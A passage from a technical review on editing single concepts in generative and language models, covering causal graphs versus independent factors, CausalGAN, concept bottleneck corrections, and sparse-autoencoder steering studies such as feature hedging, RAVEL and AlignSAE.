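| Dogs: working dog or pet | 55.6% | 53.0% | 46.8% | 68.3% |
| Phone sensors: activity | 71.2% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 86.2% |
| Electric motors: type of fault | 72.7% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 90.7% |

The new method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.8 percentage points across the study's seven datasets. On the coloured digits, the method of Funke and colleagues did much worse than training on labels alone. That test was built to contain this kind of hidden variation, because a label such as "even" covers more than one digit and how often each colour occurs varies by digit. On the phone sensors, where nobody constructed the correlations, their method did about as well as training on labels alone.

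It is less clear that finding the right modes explains the improvement. On the dog pictures, where the true modes are breeds, the clusters were only 26 per cent accurate, yet the method beat the best alternative by 12 points.

### When one concept causes another

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each concept to the concepts it directly affects, for example from age to hair colour. If no hidden cause affects two of the concepts, their joint density is the product of each concept's density given its direct causes, $\mathrm{pa}_k$:

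$$p(c) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k).$$

If age $a$ affects hair colour $h$, their *causal factorization* is $p(a)\,p(h \mid a)$. When the causal graph has no arrows, the factorization reduces to the product of the marginals. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative models, therefore describes mutually independent labels as a trivial causal graph. The factorized density that Esser and colleagues call for is this special case.

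An *intervention* sets a concept from outside, as a hairdresser does with dye. It replaces the term for that concept and leaves all the other terms as they were:

$$p(c \mid do(c_j = v)) = \mathbf{1}[c_j = v] \prod_{k \neq j} p(c_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c_j = v]$ is 1 if $c_j$ has the chosen value and 0 otherwise.

Setting a concept is a different operation from selecting examples that already have it. Suppose half the people in a collection are over 60, and 80 per cent of that half have grey hair, compared with 10 per cent of the younger half. If we dye everyone's hair grey, half the people are still over 60. If we instead select the people who already have grey hair, $0.40/0.45 = 89$ per cent of them are over 60.

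If we set everyone's age to over 60, $p(h \mid a)$ remains, and 80 per cent of people have grey hair. A user who wants an older face with the original hair has to set both age and hair. The ideal editor therefore lets a change in age affect the hair unless the user holds the hair fixed, and never lets a change in hair affect age.

### Independent factors as separate causes

Independent factors can be the right choice for such an editor if they represent age and everything else that affects whether hair is grey, rather than age and grey hair. Let $e$ stand for these other influences, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of age. Suppose people over 60 have grey hair if $e < 0.8$, and younger people if $e < 0.1$. Changing only the age factor from young to old then turns the hair grey for the 70 per cent of young people with $e$ between 0.1 and 0.8.

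The earlier beard factor, a rank among portraits of the same sex, works the same way. Changing only the sex factor made beards appear, which was a failure for a user who wanted to change a single concept but would be right for a user who also wanted the consequences of that change. Similarly, the independent code for height and foot length would be right if being taller made people's feet grow, but it is wrong if height and foot length have a common cause.

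The causal graph does not determine the result for a particular person. Suppose the rule for people over 60 is instead that hair is grey if $e > 0.2$. Eighty per cent of them would still have grey hair, so the rule fits the collection equally well, but every young person with grey hair would regain their hair colour with age. As *CausalGAN* acknowledges, many sets of functions explain the same joint density even when the graph is known.

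### Setting a moustache and selecting one

CausalGAN generates faces in two stages. The first network computes nine labels, including male, moustache and smiling, each from random noise and its direct causes in a graph that the user supplies. The second network turns the labels into an image. The user can set a label by overriding its value, or select for it by generating repeatedly until the wanted value occurs.

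The graph has an arrow from male to moustache. Setting the moustache label therefore leaves the share of men at 42 per cent, and the generated images include women with moustaches, although the training data had none. When the user selects for moustaches instead, all the example images show men. The graph also has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth. Setting the mouth to open leaves the share of people smiling at 48 per cent, whereas 76 per cent of the people with open mouths in the data are smiling.

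These percentages follow from the labels and the graph, so the images only add evidence that the second network can draw unfamiliar combinations. The theoretical guarantee requires every combination of labels to have positive probability, and the moustache labels do not meet this requirement. According to *CausalGAN*, the network can still extrapolate if it is not trained for very long. A correct graph can therefore specify an edit that has no examples in the decoder's training data, and the result then depends on how the decoder generalises.

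### Scoring a factor by interventions

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, base a measure of disentanglement on interventions. They assume that the concepts may share causes but do not affect each other, much as Wang and Jordan later did. A factor should then stay the same when its own concept is fixed and someone sets the others to new values. The *interventional robustness score* measures this in four steps:

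1. Set the factor's own concept to some value and compute the factor's average, with the other concepts as frequent as in the whole collection.
2. Set the other concepts to every possible combination in turn, and record the largest distance from that average.
3. Repeat for every value of the factor's own concept, and average the results by how often each value occurs.
4. Divide by the factor's largest distance from its overall average when no concept is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

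Suppose half of all people are tall and half have long feet. A height factor is 1 for tall people and 0 for everyone else, with 0.2 added for anyone with long feet. With height fixed, setting foot length moves the factor at most 0.1 from its average. With nothing fixed, the factor ranges from 0 to 1.2, so it is at most 0.6 from its average. The score is $1 - 0.1/0.6 = 0.83$.

A correlation between height and foot length does not change this score, because the first step averages over the foot lengths of the whole population, not just those of tall people. But if height affected foot length, this average would no longer describe the result of setting height. The calculation also requires labelled examples of every combination it compares.

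Suter and colleagues scored five types of variational autoencoder on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. β-TCVAE had the highest robustness score (0.72) but the lowest score on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement measure (0.16). The ordinary VAE was the least robust, at 0.33. In a DIP-VAE model, one factor ranked in the top 18 per cent on Eastwood and Williams's measure but in the bottom 4 per cent for robustness. On average it followed the shape's size closely, but changes in position or orientation could still alter it a lot.

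The score can therefore reveal side effects that don't show up in averages. But dSprites contains every combination of concept values exactly once, so its concepts are independent. The experiment did not test the score on concepts with common causes, the case that motivated the score.

### Corrections that spread to other concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it, which may also correct the species. In the standard version, the correction doesn't change the other concept predictions, but some systems change correlated concepts on purpose.

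Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that if a user says a bird is mainly yellow, the model should also become more confident that its crown is yellow. Their model predicts a joint normal density for the concepts' log-odds, $\eta$, with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. When a correction moves the first log-odds to $\eta_1'$, the mean of the second becomes

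$$\mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1).$$

A 99 per cent confidence region determines the size of the correction, and for a single concept it allows a shift of up to 2.58 standard deviations. If both concepts start with even odds, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the maximum shift in the first raises the log-odds of the second by 2.06, to a probability of 0.89.

Papers in this field call such corrections interventions, but the formula describes selection. For example, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the goal of an intervention as estimating $p(\hat y \mid c_j = \alpha, x)$, the probability of a prediction given the image and the concept's value. Selection suits a correction because the user is reporting a fact about the bird without changing it. Similarly, learning that someone has naturally grey hair should raise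 our estimate of their age, but dyeing it grey should not. Corrections therefore require the joint density of the concepts but no causal graph.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data, on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and on CIFAR-10 images with 143 concepts that another model had labelled. Before any corrections, it classified 69.9 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for a standard bottleneck model. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 71.7 and 69.7 per cent.

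When they corrected the most uncertain concepts first, their model's accuracy rose significantly faster than that of the other models, especially over the first few corrections. A model that predicts each concept from the image and the previous concepts matched or overtook theirs only after they had corrected nearly all the concepts, and it took 15 times as long to make predictions.

Choosing carefully which concepts to correct can also reduce the number of corrections needed. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a selection policy that halves the error after 12 corrections on average, whereas random selection needs 43. If corrections spread to related concepts, a user's mistakes spread too. Even a true correction can make the model's predictions worse for unusual examples. In the beard table, learning that someone has a beard raises the probability that the person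 is a man to 96 per cent, even if the person is one of the bearded women.

### When the causal graph is wrong

An editor that intervenes needs more than the joint density. Three different graphs fit the collection of people with grey and other hair equally well, but they give different results:

| Graph | Share over 60 after setting hair to grey | Share with grey hair after setting age to over 60 |
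|---|---|---|
| Age affects hair | 50% | 80% |
| Hair affects age | 89% | 45% |
| A common cause affects both | 50% | 45% |

*CausalGAN* tests this on the celebrity labels. One version of the graph connected every pair of labels, and another reversed all of its arrows. The label network matched the training data almost perfectly with both graphs, so a good fit is not evidence that the arrows point the right way. According to *CausalGAN*, if the arrows are wrong, selecting examples still gives correct results but setting values does not.

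Missing arrows are easier to detect, because they rule out some correlations. The original graph treated age and sex as unrelated, although they are correlated in the data. The network's label distribution stayed about 0.14 from the true one in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Connecting every pair of labels avoids this error, but someone still has to choose the direction of each arrow.

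*CausalGAN* also assumes that no hidden cause affects two labels. Suppose a user leaves age and sex out of the graph for height and foot length, and draws an arrow from height to foot length to account for the correlation. The model then fits the data, but it wrongly predicts that making someone one standard deviation taller would lengthen their feet by 0.8 standard deviations. To find the right graph, users need experiments or knowledge from outside the data. Common knowledge is enough for hair and age, but it may not be enough for concepts that researchers find inside a network.

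## Editing single concepts in language models

To edit a concept such as tense or sentiment in a language model, researchers first have to find it in the model's activations. They mostly use sparse autoencoders and linear probes, neither of which requires the concepts to be independent. Work on language models therefore helps to test whether editing single concepts requires a factorized density.

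### How a sparse autoencoder or a probe finds a concept

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as an activation vector $h$, which it updates layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a much longer vector of features, $f$, and then rebuilds it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero, and the Top-K version keeps only the $k$ largest values. Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, plus a sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_i |f_i|$ in the ReLU version.

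Features can be sparse without being independent. Suppose two features each have strength 1 on 10 per cent of tokens and are otherwise zero. An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ averages $0.2\lambda$ whether the features always occur together, never occur together or are independent. Unlike a penalty on total correlation, it therefore does not rule out features that faithfully represent correlated concepts. The L1 penalty also favours particular axes. If one concept is active with strength 1, the penalty is $\lambda$ when the concept has its own axis, but $1.41\lambda$ when a 45-degree rotation spreads it over two features.

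A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h + b$. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights until this sum matches the log-odds that the concept is present, for example that a sentence is in the past tense.

### How steering changes the activations

*Steering* changes a feature while the model runs. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, set one feature to $\alpha$ times its largest value in the training data, decoded the result, and added back the original reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$. Because the decoder is linear, everything cancels except

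$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha m_i - f_i)\,d_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the largest value of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. So steering moves the activations along one fixed direction. If the user changes nothing, the output stays exactly the same. The translator of Esser and colleagues achieves this with an exact inverse, while here it comes from adding back the error.

In their main experiment, Mueller and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$. This sets the feature to five times its largest value in the training data, far outside its support. Even a factorized support would not guarantee that such an edit gives a valid representation.

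### How correlation distorts an autoencoder with too few features

Correlation between concepts affects the reconstruction error, though it may not affect the sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with an autoencoder that has a single feature. Its inputs combine two perpendicular directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, each present only when its concept is present.

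Suppose the feature responds only to the first concept. To minimise the squared error, the autoencoder should output the average input with that concept when the feature is on, and the average input without it when the feature is off. The feature's decoder direction is the difference between these averages,

$$d_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,d_2,$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability of the second concept given the first. If the concepts are independent, the bracket is zero and the direction is clean. If the second concept occurs in 20 per cent of examples with the first and 10 per cent of examples without it, the direction includes $0.1\,d_2$. With the percentages reversed, it includes $-0.1\,d_2$.

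The trained autoencoders followed this pattern. The feature represented only the first concept when the two were independent, but mixed in the second, with the expected sign, when they were correlated. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing for the positive correlation but not for the negative one. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". The same problem affected the beard edits of Esser and colleagues, whose editing direction came from averages over bearded and beardless faces.

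When the autoencoder had a feature for each concept, it recovered both despite the correlation. But extra features cause another problem when one concept occurs only with another. For example, every mention of New York also mentions a US city. Separate New York and US-city features, each active at strength 1, have a total penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single New York feature that also contains the US-city direction has a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder may therefore learn a US-city feature that stays off for New York, which is known as feature absorption.

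To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained autoencoders and continued training. If the old features contained parts of concepts that now had their own features, the extra training should remove those parts. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, hedging fell sharply as the number of features grew from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero. Absorption gets worse with more features, so changing the size of the autoencoder reduces one problem but worsens the other. Matryoshka autoencoders, which require small groups of features to reconstruct the activations on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging for the same reason.

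### Four labelled concepts in artificial sentences

In ordinary text, nobody knows the full list of concepts, so it is hard to tell what else an edit has changed. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labelled passive, past, neutral and news.

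They then varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the sentences used to train the autoencoders and probes, but kept the two uncorrelated in the test sentences. They left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged.

One of the methods, the sparse shift autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct the difference between two sentences' activations from a few changed features. This resembles the training on pairs described earlier, except that it pairs sentences at random and needs no labels. Earlier theory shows that, under certain assumptions, such differences identify the concepts.

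For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated most with it and measured that correlation on the test sentences. Probes scored highest by a clear margin, and their scores held steady until the correlation between the two concepts passed about 0.5. Shift autoencoders scored lower than probes at most correlation levels but remained steady up to a reported correlation of 1.0.

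That last figure may overstate the difficulty of the test. According to the paper, the sentiments stay evenly divided in sentences outside science. With four equally common domains, the correlation is only 0.58 even if every science sentence is positive, and it cannot exceed 0.82 no matter how common science sentences become. So even the hardest setting may have included positive sentences from other domains, which help to separate the two concepts.

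The autoencoders scored high on the DCI measure of disentanglement, because most features carried information about only one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept nearly as well as the method allowed generally took about 10 features, and more for ReLU autoencoders.

### What steering one feature changes

Mueller and colleagues expected from these scores that steering a single feature might not change its concept enough but would not affect the other concepts. To test this, they steered the feature most correlated with each concept value and used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the effect on all the values.

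Let $S_{ij}$ be the size of the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when the user steers the feature for value $i$. Two ratios summarise the results:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_j S_{ij}}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_j S_{ji}}.$$

Both sums cover only the values of other concepts, so for "science" they leave out "news", "fantasy" and "other", which belong to the same concept. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects. Independence compares that intended effect with the effects that other features have on the concept. Despite its name, it does not measure statistical independence.

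Both ratios can exceed 1 because neither sum includes the intended effect. A selectivity of 0.3 means the intended effect is 0.3 times the sum of the side effects. For science, that sum has seven terms, so the average side effect is 48 per cent as large as the intended effect. A science feature that changed all these values equally would have a selectivity of 0.14.

Each cell gives the average score, with the best score for any single concept value in brackets:

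| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
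| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally raised the intended concept but also changed others. In every row, the combined side effects were larger on average than the intended effect. High disentanglement scores therefore did not predict selective edits.

Correlation in the autoencoders' training data was not the main cause of the side effects. Selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons, and steering one feature could change several concepts even when the two concepts were nearly independent. However, the experiment did not control correlations in the much larger text datasets used to train the language models, and those correlations may have shaped how the later layers respond.

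Both models are small, and the artificial sentences are much less varied than ordinary text. The study covers only four concepts, each with a few fixed values. The comparison between autoencoders is not quite fair, because the shift autoencoders used the final layer and the others used the middle layer. The scores are still strong evidence against assuming that editing a feature which recognises one concept will change only that concept.

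### Why edits can add up and still have side effects

The side effects do not appear to arise from interactions between the features. Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added up their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. Across several steering strengths, the sum explained at least 98 per cent of the variance in the combined effect ($R^2 \ge 0.98$). This held for both models, all three types of autoencoder, and both correlations in the table. They call features with this property disjoint.

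The effects of steering two features can be additive without being selective. Suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 1 and of positive sentiment by 0.5, while steering the sentiment feature raises them by 0.4 and 1, respectively. If steering both raises them by 1.4 and 1.5, the effects add without interaction, even though each feature changes both concepts.

Likewise, the effects of the two factors in the independent code for height and foot length are always additive, so a test for interactions cannot detect that raising the height factor also lengthens the feet.

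The effects of edits in different layers do not always add up. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) edited single neurons in the attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. They tested pairs of neurons from different layers of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on English-to-French translation. The paired neurons interacted, and their best edit strengths differed. Editing some of the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit made the correct translation less likely.

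An edit in an early layer changes the activations in later layers, including those that a second edit will change. Two edits in the same layer add to one vector before the later layers process it. This may explain part of the difference, although the studies also edited different kinds of units and measured different outputs.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Steering may work poorly because researchers choose features by the text that activates them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. They score each feature using the words that its direction favours most when translated directly into the model's vocabulary. The input score measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature,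 and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes.

Steering worked much better with features that had high output scores than with features that had high input scores, even when the latter seemed relevant to the concept. Mueller and colleagues chose features by their correlations with the input, so they may have steered the wrong ones. When they instead selected for features that produce the concept, using estimated influence on the final-layer probe, the edits had larger effects but were slightly less selective.

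Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report better steering with features selected using labelled data. They matched features of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also required a minimum output score, which helped only modestly. For several sites, steering scored close to a standard fine-tuning method on the AxBench steering benchmark, but below asking for the topic in the prompt.

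AxBench uses a language model to rate whether the text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the requested concept. These ratings can reveal general damage, but they do not measure whether tense or sentiment stayed the same. The improvement is therefore good evidence that steering became stronger, but much weaker evidence that it is selective. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

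The spread of concepts over many features also affects editing. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing the features whose activity correlates most with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Features that point in much the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, so using several of the features that a concept is split across may help.

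Even a single feature may not have a consistent effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's scores for the next token changed. Few features changed these scores in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as a city's country, more often had structured effects, but usually along several directions. Features involved in tasks such as copying had scattered effects, which makes sense because removing a feature that supports copying affects a different word in each text.

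Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 65,536 features of the image encoder CLIP for how clearly they match a named concept and how well they steer a model that describes images. Only 19 per cent scored above average on both. Of the features that matched a concept clearly, 49 per cent also steered well, compared with 44 per cent of all features, so how easy a feature is to interpret is a weak predictor of how well it steers. Removing the least useful features and adding new ones for chosen concepts improved interpretability by 32.1 per cent and steering by 14.5 per cent on average.

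### Changing one attribute and preserving the others

Turning a feature up to an extreme value is a harsh test. A swap is milder, because it gives the feature a value that it takes on another input. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from such swaps, with five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. To test a candidate feature for a city's continent, one would:

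1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature's value.
2. Ask which continent Paris is in, and insert Tokyo's value. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Ask which language people speak in Paris, and insert the same value. The answer should still be French.

The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute as intended. The *isolation* score is the share of swaps that preserve each other attribute, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. An edit that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so its overall score is 0.5. An edit that replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's also scores about 0.5, because it changes the chosen attribute but fails to preserve the others.

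Some tests require combinations of attributes that cannot occur. Changing the country of Paris to Japan while preserving its continent produces a Japanese city in Europe, which lies outside the support of the data. A user might also want the continent to change with the country, as grey hair should change with age, but the benchmark would count that as a failure. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be impossible to separate in a given model.

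Of the methods tested on Llama2-7B, a multi-task version of distributed alignment search performed best. It learns directions in the activations along which replacing the values changes the chosen attribute and preserves the others. The method requires labelled examples and uses a rotation, which is exactly reversible. It has an advantage over a sparse autoencoder because it is trained directly for the effects that the benchmark measures, while a sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations from a few features. But the result also suggests that anyone who wants selective edits should train for them.

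Later work on sparse autoencoders has had less success at editing single concepts. *C²R* (2026) added a penalty that encourages features to be consistent across examples, which reduced feature splitting and absorption but left the RAVEL score about the same. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained autoencoders on activations of Gemma-2-2B that had been whitened, or transformed so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In one configuration, about 70% of swaps changed the intended attribute (a cause score of 0.698) and about 74% of checks on other attributes passed (an isolation score of 0.736), for an overall score of 0.717. Removing correlations between the layer's coordinates was therefore not enough for clean edits.

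These scores do not measure edits to single features either. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features needed to change a city's country. Their method selected 2,828 features from a Top-K autoencoder and 12,900 from a ReLU autoencoder, out of about 65,000 in each. A large number is not surprising, since different countries may need different features. But editing "country" then requires changing a large block of features, much as Esser and colleagues' translator uses a block of coordinates for each concept.

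### Giving each concept its own feature

Labels can also give each concept its own feature. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and then continue training with a reserved feature, or slot, for every named concept. Their concepts are relations between a person and a fact, such as birth date or university. The second stage adds three terms to the loss:

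- A classification term makes the slot for the relation in a question more active than the other slots.
- A decorrelation term penalises correlation between the slots and the unlabelled features, so that less information about the concepts leaks into the latter.
- An answer term requires the slots to contain enough information to predict the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after training it on questions about 1,000 invented people. With six relations, swapping concepts succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time. On a harder task that combines two relations, swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder scored zero on the mutual information gap for all six relations. This measure is higher when a single feature captures each concept.

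The results show that labels can produce features that are easy to find and control, but they are weaker evidence that correlated facts can be edited separately. Each question asks about one relation, so a swap changes which fact the model looks up. It does not test whether changing someone's employer would leave the city where they work unchanged. Yang and colleagues also point out that the match between slots and concepts comes from their training and may not reflect how the model originally represented the relations.

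Their decorrelation term is a limited form of the independence that Esser and colleagues wanted, because it separates the concept slots from everything else but does not make them independent of one another. The classification term makes the slots strongly dependent, since only one relation is correct for each question. If the six relations are equally common and exactly one slot is active at a time, the on-off states of the slots have a total correlation of 1.3 bits, and only 6 of their 64 combinations occur. The slots would then have neither a factorized density nor a factorized support, although swaps between them usually work.
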